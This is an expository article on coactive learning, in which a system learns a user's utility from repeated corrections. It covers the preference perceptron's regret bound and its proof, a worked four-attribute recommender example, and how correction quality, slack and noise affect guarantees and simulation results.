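# Regret guarantees for learning a user's objective from repeated corrections

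## What it means to learn a user's utility from corrections

In coactive learning, a system proposes an output, the user returns a better one, and the system updates its estimate of what the user wants before the next request arrives. This is a form of online learning, in which a system learns while it acts, from data that arrive one item at a time. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011) briefly introduced coactive learning, and *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) developed it in full.

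When a user corrects a system, they provide something better than what it offered, though probably not the best thing possible, and they don't give either a numerical score. For example, if a search engine shows the results A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the system can infer that this user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. Similarly, a user might browse a film service and rent a different film from the one it recommended, or fix a few phrases in a machine translation.

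The main results about this model are upper bounds on how much the user loses over a long series of such exchanges. These bounds are theorems, so they apply to a real correction process only to the extent that it meets their assumptions.

### One round

Each round t has four steps.

1. The system receives a context x_t, such as a query, a task or a set of feasible options.
2. It presents the output y_t that scores highest on its current estimate of the user's utility.
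3. The user returns a correction ȳ_t, an output that the user values more than y_t.
4. The system updates its estimate.

The contexts can come in any order, can differ in every round, and need not follow a fixed probability distribution. Shivaswamy and Joachims also assume little about the user, whom they picture looking through a limited set of alternatives and returning the best one. Such a user can recognise an improvement but cannot search through every possible ranking of a thousand documents, which the system could do if it knew the user's utility.

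### Utility and regret

Utility, U(x, y), is the user's true valuation of output y in context x. In most of the theorems it is a weighted sum:

U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y)

Here φ is the feature map, which turns an output into a list of measured attributes, and w* is the user's weight vector, which sets how much each attribute counts. The system is given φ from the start but not w*, so in round t it uses an estimate w_t, and step 2 finds the output y with the largest w_t·φ(x_t, y). The user doesn't have to know w* either, since people can prefer one ranking to another without being able to say how much each property matters to them. The bounds also depend on a constant R, the largest length (Euclidean norm) that the list of attributes can have.

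The regret of a round is the utility of the best output available in that round, y*_t, minus the utility of the output that the system presented:

U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)

Cumulative regret is the sum of these differences over T rounds, and average regret is that sum divided by T. The system cannot compute its own regret because it receives no utility values, only pairs of outputs in which the user prefers the second.

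A typical guarantee is that average regret tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows, or equivalently, that cumulative regret grows more slowly than T. Suppose cumulative regret is at most 10√T. After 100 rounds, the user has lost at most 100 units of utility, or 1 per round. After 10,000 rounds, the user has lost at most 1,000 units, or 0.1 per round. Reducing the bound on average regret by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the bound on cumulative regret keeps growing.

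That guarantee limits the average loss but does not determine when losses occur. If the loss in a round is at most 20 units, a total of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds could mean a loss of 0.1 in every round or 50 complete failures, some of them near the end. The guarantee also requires a limit on the loss in any one round. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) explains that if an adversary could keep shrinking the scale of the losses, the algorithm would never make up for its loss in the first step. In the coactive model, R limits the loss in each round to at most 2R‖w*‖.

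Regret also does not account for damage that carries over between rounds, because the benchmark in round t is the best output available in that round. If an early output permanently removes good options, later outputs are compared with the best of what remains, and their regret can be zero while the user is much worse off than before. Low regret also does not by itself imply that w_t has come close to w*, because regret depends only on the outputs.

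The benchmark in coactive regret differs from the one in Orabona's (2019) textbook *Online Learning*, where an algorithm is "no-regret" when its average loss approaches or beats that of every *fixed* decision, one choice held through all rounds. Coactive regret compares the system with the best output of each round. This looks far more demanding, but it is attainable because a single w* determines all those best outputs. As long as w* doesn't change, every correction is evidence about the same weights, though learned weights that pick the best output in one context can still fail in another that depends on different attributes.

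### What the system receives from the user

Coactive learning is one of several models of repeated choice, which differ mainly in the feedback the learner receives. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a system that must pick one of ten labels for each item. The environment might reveal the correct label or only whether the system's pick was right, and the achievable regret depends on which. The table describes the four models that matter here, using a film recommender as the example.

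| Model | The system's move | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | recommends film A | the user's rating of A |
| Experts | recommends film A | the user's rating of every film |
| Dueling bandits | shows films A and B | which of the two the user prefers |
| Coactive learning | recommends film A | film C, which the user prefers to A |

A bandit learner gets feedback only on the option it chooses, so it has to use some rounds to try new ones. An expert learner gets feedback on every option in each round, but few users will rate the whole catalogue. Both need numerical rewards, and Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that many applications offer only comparisons between pairs of alternatives.

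Dueling bandits and coactive learning both learn from comparisons, but they differ in who picks the second option. In the classical dueling problem, as *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) formulates it, the learner selects both options and receives one binary answer, drawn at random with odds that depend on the pair. If both options are poor, the answer only ranks two poor options. In coactive learning, the user supplies the second option, so the user does the exploring and the system receives a whole object with all its measured attributes. This is why Shivaswamy and Joachims place the model between bandits and experts. However, the user must be able to find and produce something better, rather than just choose between two options.

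### Online gradient descent

Many of the coactive algorithms adapt a method from online convex optimization, where a learner picks a point in a convex set (one without holes or dents), then receives the round's convex loss function and incurs the loss at its point. Online gradient descent, which Zinkevich introduced in 2003, takes a step from the current point in the direction in which the latest loss falls fastest. If the step ends outside the set, it moves to the nearest point inside. Let D be the diameter of the set, G the steepest slope that any loss can have, and η the step size. The cumulative regret over T rounds against any fixed point is then at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. Small steps make the first term large because the learner is slow to leave a bad starting point, and large steps make the second term large because each new loss moves the point too far. Orabona shows that η = D/(G√T)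 balances the two terms and gives a bound of DG√T. Hazan obtains (3/2)GD√T with steps that shrink over time, and shows that no algorithm can improve on the order of DG√T in the worst case. A coactive system never receives a loss function, so it has no gradient to follow. Shivaswamy and Joachims rely on an older result that a direction within a right angle of the gradient, on average, is enough, and the difference in features between correction and output can serve as that direction.

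### A recommender with four attributes

So far the feature map has contained everything the user values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when the objective leaves some of it out. In the paper's example, the user is the designer of a content recommender, whose utility is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents people's finite attention and the finite space on a screen. The paper also gives each attribute a lower limit, which is 0 in the calculations below.

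Ad revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore give the system an objective containing only ad revenue and engagement quality. This objective is an incomplete proxy because it leaves out diversity and community well-being, which are called its unmentioned attributes.

When the sum of squares is limited, spreading the budget evenly over the attributes being counted gives the largest total. If all four attributes are counted, each gets 5 and the utility is 20. The proxy includes only two, so the system puts √50 ≈ 7.07 into each of those and nothing into the others.

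| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | Utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | 5.86 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the proxy rises by 4.14 while utility falls by 5.86. The middle row is a plausible correction. A user who receives (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) might return (7, 7, 1, 1), which gives up almost nothing and restores a little diversity and well-being. This correction recovers 1.86 of the 5.86 units of utility lost, about 32%.

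How much the system can learn from that correction depends on its feature map. In the first case, the system measures all four attributes but starts with the wrong weights, (1, 1, 0, 0). The basic coactive rule, the preference perceptron, adds the correction's features minus the output's to the weights. That difference is (−0.07, −0.07, 1, 1), so the new weights are (0.93, 0.93, 1, 1). The next output has a utility of 19.99, which means one mediocre correction has removed nearly all the regret.

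Suppose instead that a system's feature map contains only revenue and engagement. The same correction is now a difference of (−0.07, −0.07), slightly worsening both. The weights go from (1, 1) to (0.93, 0.93), but their ratio stays the same, so the next output is again (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The two systems behave identically in the first round and have the same regret, so someone who watches only that round cannot tell a wrong weight from a missing attribute.

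### What to check before relying on a bound

1. **The quality of the corrections.** The standard theorems call for α-informative corrections, which gain at least a fraction α of the utility still to be gained in the round. Where corrections fall short, the shortfall (the slack) enters the bound as an extra term.

2. **The number of attributes the user values.** The more there are, the more corrections the system may need. A guarantee that takes hold after a million rounds is of little use to a person who will make fifty corrections.

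3. **The stability of the user's utility.** One w* has to account for all the rounds. If the user's priorities shift, early corrections point towards weights that no longer apply.

4. **The completeness of the objective.** *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), which extends the method, notes that coactive learning presupposes access to the complete feature map at all times, for user and system alike. Even a milder mismatch has a cost. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated corrections from relevance labels that no weighting of their features could reproduce exactly, average regret levelled off above zero.

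5. **The reach of the system.** R appears in the bounds as a constant, and in the recommender example it is 10. A stronger optimizer can push the attributes of the world further, which makes R larger, and with it the most that a single bad round can cost.

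## The basic learning rule and the proof of its bound

Any bound on regret has to depend on how good the corrections are, because a system learns little from a user who returns something barely better than the output. Shivaswamy and Joachims grade a correction by the share of the available improvement that it achieves. A correction is strictly α-informative if

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ≥ α · (U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t))

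where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The left side is the utility that the correction gained, and the bracket on the right is the regret of the round. With α = 1, the user returns the best output available. With α = 0.1, the user closes at least a tenth of the gap.

Real users won't manage this in every round, so the general definition adds a slack term ξ_t:

U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) = α · (U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) − ξ_t

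Slack is positive when a correction falls short of the α-informative condition and negative when the correction exceeds it. Since ξ_t can take any value, this equation fits every correction, including one that makes the output worse. The 2015 definition lets corrections that exceed the condition offset those that fall short. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) allowed only slack of zero or more, so a correction that fell short always raised the bound, and better corrections could not offset the increase.

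### The preference perceptron

The preference perceptron starts with w_1 = 0 and updates its weights after each correction by the rule

w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)

When the user raises or lowers an attribute, its weight rises or falls by the same amount. If the user returns the output unchanged, the weights stay as they are. The rule has no settings to tune. It doesn't use α, which appears only in the analysis, so nobody has to know in advance how good the corrections will be.

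The preference perceptron is named after the perceptron, an early classification algorithm that also learns by adding and subtracting feature vectors. Unlike the classical perceptron, which must receive the correct label, it can learn from an output that is merely better than its own. Its guarantee limits the utility lost rather than the number of mistakes, so small errors count less than large ones.

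Theorem 1 of Shivaswamy and Joachims states that, for any w* and any α in the allowed range,

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σξ_t + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T)

The first term is the average slack divided by α, and the second shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. If every correction is strictly α-informative, the first term is zero and average regret goes to zero at a rate of 1/√T.

### The proof

Let Δ_t = φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t) be the correction's features minus the output's, so the update is w_{t+1} = w_t + Δ_t. The proof uses the norm of the final weight vector and its inner product with w*.

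**Step 1: the weights grow slowly.** Expanding the square gives

‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + 2w_t·Δ_t + ‖Δ_t‖²

The middle term is zero or negative. The system chose y_t because it scores highest under w_t, so the correction cannot score higher under the same weights, and w_t·Δ_t ≤ 0. The last term is at most 4R², because φ(x_t, ȳ_t) and φ(x_t, y_t) each have length at most R and their difference therefore has length at most 2R. Each round thus adds at most 4R² to the squared length. Starting from zero, after T rounds,

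‖w_{T+1}‖² ≤ 4R²T, and so ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R√T

If the middle term could be positive, T steps of length 2R could all point the same way and produce a vector of length 2RT. The final bound on average regret would then not shrink as T grows.

**Step 2: the inner product with w* adds up the improvements.** The final weight vector is the sum of all the differences Δ_t, and w*·Δ_t is the utility of the correction minus the utility of the output. Therefore

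w*·w_{T+1} = Σ(U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t))

**Step 3: Cauchy-Schwarz connects the two.** By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. So

Σ(U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) ≤ ‖w*‖·‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

This limits the total improvement a user can make over T rounds, because repeated large improvements would make w_{T+1} longer than step 1 permits.

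**Step 4: the quality of the corrections turns improvement into regret.** By the definition with slack, the total improvement equals α times the cumulative regret minus the total slack. Substituting this into step 3 gives

α · (cumulative regret) − Σξ_t ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T

Moving the slack to the right and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

### Where the assumptions enter

The quality of the corrections matters only in step 4. The limit in step 3 holds for any corrections, but it applies to improvement rather than regret. If a user accepts every output, there are no improvements, so step 3 holds trivially while regret can stay high. That regret appears as slack in the theorem.

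Step 2 requires the same w* in every round and a feature map that contains everything w* gives weight to. Otherwise w*·Δ_t would not equal the change in the user's utility, and the sum would not reduce to one inner product. In step 1, R limits how far one correction can move the weights. No step depends on where the contexts come from, so the theorem covers contexts in any order, even one chosen to make learning difficult.

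Step 1 also assumes that the system finds the best output for its current weights and that the correction was among the options it searched. The first assumption often fails in planning problems. For example, finding the best delivery route through many stops may take too long, so a system returns one that no small change would improve. A user's correction can then score higher than the output on the system's own estimate, which makes w_t·Δ_t positive, and the weights can grow faster than 2R√T.

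*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) repairs this step for experts who correct an output through a series of small edits, each raising its utility by at least κ. The system observes the whole series and learns from the last version whose estimated utility is no higher than the original output's, which restores w_t·Δ_t ≤ 0. Such a version always exists because the output was locally optimal under the system's estimate, so the first edit cannot have raised its estimated utility.

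The expert's effort, measured in edits, is also bounded. With the ordinary update, the average number of edits per round is at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T). If the system multiplies each update by the number of edits, the total over all rounds is at most 4R²‖w*‖²/κ², however long the process runs. Both bounds count only the edits up to the version the system learns from, so the expert's real effort can be higher. Both also grow as κ shrinks, so the guarantee is much weaker for an expert who makes edits that bring only tiny improvements.

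### The recommender with all four attributes

In the content recommender of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a system that measures all four attributes but starts with the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) has a regret of 5.86 in its first round. Suppose the user replaces its output, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with (6.6, 6.6, 2, 2). This state is feasible, since the squares of its values sum to 95.12, and its utility is 17.2. The correction recovers 3.06 of the 5.86 units, or 52%.

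The feature difference is (−0.47, −0.47, 2, 2), and adding it to the weights gives (0.53, 0.53, 2, 2). The table shows the process for two corrections.

| Round | Weights | Output | Regret | Correction | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 5.86 | (6.6, 6.6, 2, 2) | 52% |
| 2 | (0.53, 0.53, 2, 2) | (1.81, 1.81, 6.84, 6.84) | 2.71 | (3, 3, 6.3, 6.3) | 48% |
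| 3 | (1.72, 1.72, 1.46, 1.46) | (5.39, 5.39, 4.58, 4.58) | 0.06 | | |

We can check the quantities in the proof using round 1. The inner product of the weights with w* = (1, 1, 1, 1) rises from 2 to 5.06, and this increase of 3.06 is exactly the utility gained from the correction. The squared length of the weights rises from 2 to 8.56, far less than the 4R² = 400 that step 1 allows. With α = 0.5, the slack is −0.13 in round 1 and 0.04 in round 2, so the negative slack in round 1 more than offsets the positive slack in round 2.

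The first correction overshoots. The system had neglected diversity and well-being, and after the update it gives them almost four times the weight of revenue and engagement. The weaker correction from the earlier example, (7, 7, 1, 1), left a regret of only about 0.01, because its differences happened to be about the same size as the starting weights. A better correction can therefore lead to a worse next output. The theorem limits the total regret over many rounds, but regret can still rise or fall from one round to the next.

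The theorem assumes the weights start at zero, but in this example they start at (1, 1, 0, 0). Repeating the proof from an arbitrary w_1 adds at most 2‖w_1‖‖w*‖ to the bound on total improvement, a constant whose effect on the average disappears as T grows. The nonzero start helps here because it already points partly in the direction of w*.

### How many rounds the bound implies

With no slack, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most ε once T reaches (2R‖w*‖/(αε))². In the recommender, R = 10 and ‖w*‖ = 2, so the bound is 40/(α√T). The table gives the number of rounds, starting from zero weights, before the bound falls to 20 and to 1. An average regret of 20 is the worst possible, because the best state has utility 20 and the worst has utility 0. An average regret of 1 means the user loses an average of 5% of the best utility.

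| Quality of corrections | Bound reaches 20 | Bound reaches 1 | Same context every round, system repeats the last correction: average regret at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 4 | 1,600 | 20 |
| α = 0.5 | 16 | 6,400 | 40 |
| α = 0.1 | 400 | 160,000 | 200 |

If corrections close only a tenth of the gap, the bound rules out nothing for the first 400 rounds, and it takes 160,000 rounds to reach the guarantee of 1.

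The last column comes from a much simpler strategy for a context that never changes: the system presents the user's last correction as its next output. Each strictly α-informative correction then shrinks the remaining gap by at least a fraction α, so the regrets form a geometric series with a total of at most 20/α. Shivaswamy and Joachims note that better guarantees than theirs are trivial when there are finitely many contexts. The preference perceptron's numbers are larger because they cover the case where no context ever repeats, so no old correction can serve as the next output. For a user who keeps returning to a few standard tasks, 6,400 is not an estimate of how many corrections they will have to make.

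Even with changing contexts, these are worst-case figures, because they use the full length of 2R for every feature difference. A difference can be that long only if the feature vectors of the correction and the output are exact opposites. In the recommender the attributes can't be negative, so the difference has length at most √2·R, which alone halves every figure in the "Bound reaches 1" column. The figures also leave out the negative middle term in step 1, which limits the growth of the weights in most rounds.

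Shivaswamy and Joachims found support for this when they simulated corrections on a web-search dataset and a film-rating dataset, using a linear utility so that they could set α exactly. Regret usually fell substantially within tens or hundreds of rounds. The bound for α = 0.1 is ten times the bound for α = 1, but the measured difference was much smaller, particularly in web search. One reason is that a correction may well improve the ranking more than a low α requires. Their simulated searcher went down the results until moving five of them to the top made a good enough ranking, and that ranking was often better than required.

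### A case in which the bound is exact

However, Lemma 3 of Shivaswamy and Joachims proves that every coactive algorithm has a worst case, a sequence of contexts and a w* for which its average regret is at least of order 1/√T, even if every correction is the best possible output.

The construction has T rounds and T attributes. In round t, the system answers +1 or −1, which affects only attribute t, and the user always returns the opposite answer. The vector w* is chosen after the last round, and its weight on attribute t has size 1/√T and the sign opposite to the system's answer in round t. This w* has length 1 and agrees with every correction the user made.

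The system loses 2/√T in every round. Over 100 rounds, each weight has size 0.1 and the system loses 0.2 per round, for a total of 20. Over 10,000 rounds, it loses 0.02 per round, for a total of 200. No algorithm could do better, except by guessing at random, which would only halve the loss on average, because a correction on one attribute carries no information about the next.

With R = 1, ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 1, Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 2/√T, so the preference perceptron meets its bound exactly. Each inequality in the proof becomes an equality here. The middle term in step 1 is zero because the current weights have no entry yet for the new attribute, each difference has length 2R, and the final weight vector points in the same direction as w*.

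This argument depends on an unlimited supply of new attributes, but a recommender with four attributes can supply only four. Shivaswamy and Joachims acknowledge this and leave open whether a better algorithm exists when the number of attributes is fixed. Later papers found better algorithms for this case. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method whose cumulative regret grows only in proportion to n ln T for n attributes, provided that the user always shows the best output. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) removes the explicit dependence on T and allows imperfect choices, but measures regret against what the user chose rather than the best output.

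### Updating in batches

A system with many users may not be able to update after every correction. Suppose it holds its weights fixed for k rounds and then adds all k feature differences at once. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that the second term of the bound grows by a factor of √k:

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σξ_t + 2R‖w*‖√k/(α√T)

The factor comes from step 1. Every output in the batch is the best one for the same weights, so the middle term is still zero or negative. However, the sum of k differences can be as long as 2Rk, so each of the T/k updates can add as much as 4R²k² to the squared length. This raises the bound on the total from 4R²T to 4R²kT.

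Reaching a given average regret therefore takes k times as many rounds in the worst case, though the same number of updates. In the recommender with α = 0.5 and k = 50, the 6,400 rounds become 320,000. That worst case requires the differences within a batch to have the same length and direction, as they would if the system repeated one mistake 50 times before updating. In simulations with batches of 10, 20 and 50, larger batches slowed learning, but by substantially less than √k.

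### From online convex optimization to coactive learning

The preference perceptron is one case of a general method, which treats each coactive round as a round of online convex optimization. The learner's point is w_t, and the loss function is

f_t(w) = w·(φ(x_t, y_t) − φ(x_t, ȳ_t)) = −w·Δ_t

This loss is the amount by which the output scores higher than the correction under weights w. It is linear in w, and its gradient is −Δ_t, which the system can compute from the output and the correction. At w_t the loss is nonnegative because the output has the highest score under w_t. At w* it is minus the improvement the user made.

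Now take any algorithm for online convex optimization whose regret against every fixed point is at most B(T). Applied to w*, its guarantee reads

Σf_t(w_t) + Σ(U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)) ≤ B(T)

The first sum cannot be negative, so the total improvement is at most B(T). By Step 4 of the proof, the cumulative regret is then at most (B(T) + Σξ_t)/α. Sakaue and colleagues trace this reduction to Bärmann and colleagues, who used it in 2017 for online inverse linear optimization, where a learner infers a hidden linear objective from someone's optimal choices.

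The preference perceptron is online gradient descent on these losses with a step size of 1 and no constraint on the weights. For a step size η, the bound for online gradient descent here is ‖w*‖²/(2η) + 2ηR²T. Changing η only multiplies all the weights by the same number, which does not change which output scores highest, so the bound holds for the best η, ‖w*‖/(2R√T). Substituting this value gives 2R‖w*‖√T, the bound from step 3.

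Replacing gradient descent with other algorithms gives other coactive rules, including an exponentiated and a second-order variant whose bounds depend differently on the number of attributes. Shivaswamy and Joachims also derive a convex preference perceptron for users who mind one large failure more than many small ones. It covers any convex loss that has bounded slope and does not decrease as the output gets further from the best. Average loss approaches its minimum at the same 1/√T rate. The algorithm takes steps of size 1/√t and projects the weights back into a bounded set that must contain w*. For ordinary regret it is enough that slack averages out to zero, but for these losses negative slack does not count, so a correction that improves the output more than required cannot make up for one that improves it too little.

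All of these rules get their direction from the user, which made learning much faster in simulation. On the web-search data, a dueling-bandit algorithm that tries random changes to its weights took about 28,000 rounds to reach a regret that the preference perceptron reached in fewer than 100, even though Shivaswamy and Joachims gave the bandit algorithm the best of 25 parameter settings, chosen after the fact.

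## How good the corrections must be

In the bound on average regret, two numbers describe the user: α and the slack ξ. They are easiest to read as a line. Call the regret of an output its gap, and call the utility that the user's correction adds the gain. Then

gain = α · gap − ξ

With α = 0.5 and ξ = 0.2, a user recovers 1.8 units when the output is 4 units below the best one, 0.3 units when it is 1 unit below, and nothing when it is 0.4 units below. This last gap equals ξ/α, the part of the bound that remains after many rounds, so the theorem guarantees progress only down to the point where the user stops making improvements.

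Many pairs of these two numbers can describe the same person, because someone who always closes half the gap also always closes at least a tenth of it. The theorem holds for every such pair, so we can use the one that gives the smallest bound.

A user who searches the alternatives more thoroughly has a higher α. Shivaswamy and Joachims expect the balance between α and slack to depend on the user's motivation, the difficulty of the query and the documents available. Because α is relative to the best available output, the same edit has a lower α when that output is better.

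The table applies this to four users of the four-attribute content recommender, where the best state has a utility of 20.

| What the user does | α | Average slack | What remains of the bound after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always closes half the gap | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the best output or changes nothing, each with probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 in expectation | 0 |
| Closes half the gap, but only if this gains at least 0.5 | 0.5 | less than 0.5 | less than 1 |
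| Returns the best output for revenue, engagement and diversity, and forgets well-being | 1 | 2.68 | 2.68 |

### Why more rounds do not remove slack

The second term of the bound shrinks as 1/√T because the total it limits grows only as √T and is then divided by T. Slack can add a similar amount in every round, in which case its total grows in proportion to T and its average does not shrink. In the recommender with α = 0.5 and a constant slack of 0.2, the bound is 0.4 + 80/√T, which is 1.2 after 10,000 rounds and 0.48 after a million.

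A better algorithm cannot remove this term in general. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives a construction for a related model, in which the learner sees only which of two options someone prefers. One of two actions is slightly better, but the answers are fair coin flips whichever action the learner tries. If the better action has an advantage of 0.05 in each of 1,000 episodes, the answers deviate from the true preferences by at most 50 in total. Since the learner can only guess, it picks the worse action about half the time and loses about 25, and this loss grows in proportion to the permitted deviation.

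Slack can also fade as people get better at judging what they want. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for dueling bandits, assuming the error in the user's perceived utilities shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ−1) for some ρ between 0 and 1. It proves that cumulative regret is at least of order max(√T, T^ρ) in the worst case, even if the learner knows ρ. With ρ = 0.75, average regret falls only as T^(−0.25), so a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many rounds instead of the usual 100. If ρ is at most 0.5, the user's early mistakes don't affect the rate.

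### Random error and systematic error

Corrections need to be informative only in expectation. In Corollary 2, Shivaswamy and Joachims replace the gain in each round with its average over the user's possible responses to that output in that context. The proof hardly changes, because its limit on the growth of the weights holds even for bad corrections. Taking expectations in the remaining steps gives the same bound on expected regret, though the regret in a particular run can exceed it.

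Random errors in a user's corrections can average out. Suppose that in each round, a user has a 75% chance of closing 80% of the gap and a 25% chance of making the output worse by 40% of the gap. If the gap is 4, the user either gains 3.2 or loses 1.6, for an average gain of 2. This is half the gap, so the guarantee is the same as for a user who closes half the gap every time.

The last user in the table makes a systematic error. Community well-being has no visible effect on the screen, so this user forgets it and always returns (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), which has a utility of 17.32. The system measures all four attributes and learns from these corrections, so its outputs approach the same state and regret settles at 2.68. No algorithm could do better from the corrections alone, because someone who doesn't care about well-being would return the same ones. If we apply the theorem with w* = (1,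 1, 1, 0), the slack is zero and the bound implies that the system succeeds.

An error can be random and still do harm. The Cauchy-Schwarz step in the proof bounds the total improvement from below as well as above, because the absolute value of an inner product is at most the product of the lengths. The average utility of the preference perceptron's outputs therefore approaches the average utility of the corrections. Learning works when the user always closes half the gap because the corrections would stay better than the outputs unless the gap vanished. For the same reason that the averages converge, the system does no better than its corrections in the long run.

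Suppose the user forgets one attribute per round, chosen at random. Each correction still has a utility of 17.32, so regret again settles at 2.68. But another learner could recover this loss by averaging many corrections, which gives about 4.33 for every attribute and so has the right proportions. Averaging would not help with the user who always forgets well-being, because the average for well-being would be zero.

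Errors that don't shrink with the gap are a particular problem near the optimum. Once the output is the best available, a correction can't improve it, so no gains offset the losses.

### When large failures matter more than small ones

When the user minds one large failure more than several small ones, a good correction no longer makes up for a poor one. The bound for these convex losses, Theorem 6 of Shivaswamy and Joachims, therefore uses the clipped slack ξ⁺ = max(0, ξ), which counts every shortfall and ignores every surplus. If G is the steepest slope of the loss, then

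average loss above the minimum ≤ (2G/α) · (average clipped slack) + terms that shrink as 1/√T

The slack is clipped because a unit of utility no longer has the same effect on the bound in every round. In each round, the proof multiplies the slack by the slope of the loss, which can be anything from 0 to G. The proof has to cover the worst case, in which surpluses are multiplied by 0 and shortfalls by G. The factor of 2 comes from a second term for rounds in which the correction made the output worse.

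Suppose α = 0.5 and two outputs are each 4 units below the best. If the user corrects one completely and ignores the other, the slacks are −2 and 2. Their average is 0, but the average clipped slack is 1. With G = 1, the first term of the bound is then 4. The loss at a gap of 4 can't exceed 4 anyway, so the bound gives no guarantee.

If a coin flip instead decides which outputs the user corrects, the expected gain is 2 in both rounds, so neither round has any expected slack. The expected version of Theorem 6 clips the slack only after taking this average. The guarantee therefore still holds if the user occasionally lapses at random, but not if the user habitually ignores one kind of request. For losses with strong curvature, the bound for the second-order algorithm adds a term for the square of the clipped slack, so one shortfall of 4 contributes as much to that term as sixteen shortfalls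 of 1.

### Do clicks improve a ranking?

Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether ordinary behaviour produces usable corrections, using logs from a 2007 study by Joachims and other colleagues. Sixteen undergraduates each used Google to answer the same 10 questions, five of which involved finding information and five finding a particular page. Students averaged 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. To build a correction, the researchers moved everything the student had clicked to the top of the first query's results.

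Five other students ranked the results by relevance. The researchers then scored the original and reconstructed rankings by the relevance of their top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions. The reconstructed ranking scored higher than the original on about 60% of queries and lower on about 10%. The scores were equal on the other 30%, mostly because the student had clicked only on the first result or on nothing, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

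About a third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw them with the first two swapped. The preferences inferred from their clicks were still accurate. A bad ranking makes good results harder to find, but it is also easier to improve.

This supports the basic assumption that corrections are usually improvements, at least for 16 students and one search engine. It doesn't give a value for α, which would require comparing each gain with the gain from the best possible ranking. When a student clicked on nothing, we also can't tell whether the ranking was already good or the student had given up.

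### What happened in simulation

Shivaswamy and Joachims ran their web-search simulation on Yahoo data with relevance labels from 0 to 4. They ran their film simulation on MovieLens, which has a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people. They used ratings from half of these people to build the films' features and used the other 3,020 people as simulated users.

With strictly α-informative corrections, regret approached zero at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The value of α mattered more for films, where the simulated user chose the worst film that still met the requirement. The researchers also mixed good corrections with randomly chosen objects so that α was 0.5 only in expectation. After enough rounds, regret was close to what it was when every correction met the condition, as Corollary 2 predicts.

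When the simulated searcher followed the relevance labels instead, regret levelled off above zero, and it was slightly higher for a searcher who inspected 25 results than for one who inspected 10. The labels contain errors relative to the linear utility that the experiment treats as true, and the more results a searcher compares, the more likely it is that the one labelled best is there because of an error. More effort therefore doesn't always produce better corrections. In the film data, rounding the simulated users' ratings to whole stars also raised regret.

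In web search, the second-order algorithm had a large advantage over the simpler convex preference perceptron when corrections were exact, but the two performed almost identically when corrections were noisy. However, the preference perceptron's advantage over the dueling-bandit algorithm, fewer than 100 rounds against about 28,000, was as large with noisy corrections as with exact ones.

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to nonlinear learners. Its regret bound has the same slack term, and only the second term depends on the learner. A more powerful model can therefore learn faster from the same corrections, but the slack still limits how low the bound can go.

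In tests of the method, a language model played the user. Late in training, over 35% of its corrections in a summarization task and over 45% in an assistant task were worse than the original output, yet the model being trained kept improving. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the untrained model in 67% of comparisons, with or without the wrong corrections.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because slack measures how much utility corrections lose, not how many of them are wrong. When the simulated user had no better output to offer, it returned the best of its candidates, so many of the wrong corrections probably lost little utility. We can learn little from the experiment about users who make large mistakes. The share of wrong corrections also rose as the outputs improved, as we would expect near the optimum.

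### Corrections with no guaranteed margin

If we know only that a correction is better, and not by how much, the bound gives no finite guarantee, because it grows to infinity as α approaches 0. A user who improves each output by 0.001 needs 4,000 rounds to close a gap of 4, even if the context never changes and the system always builds on the last correction.

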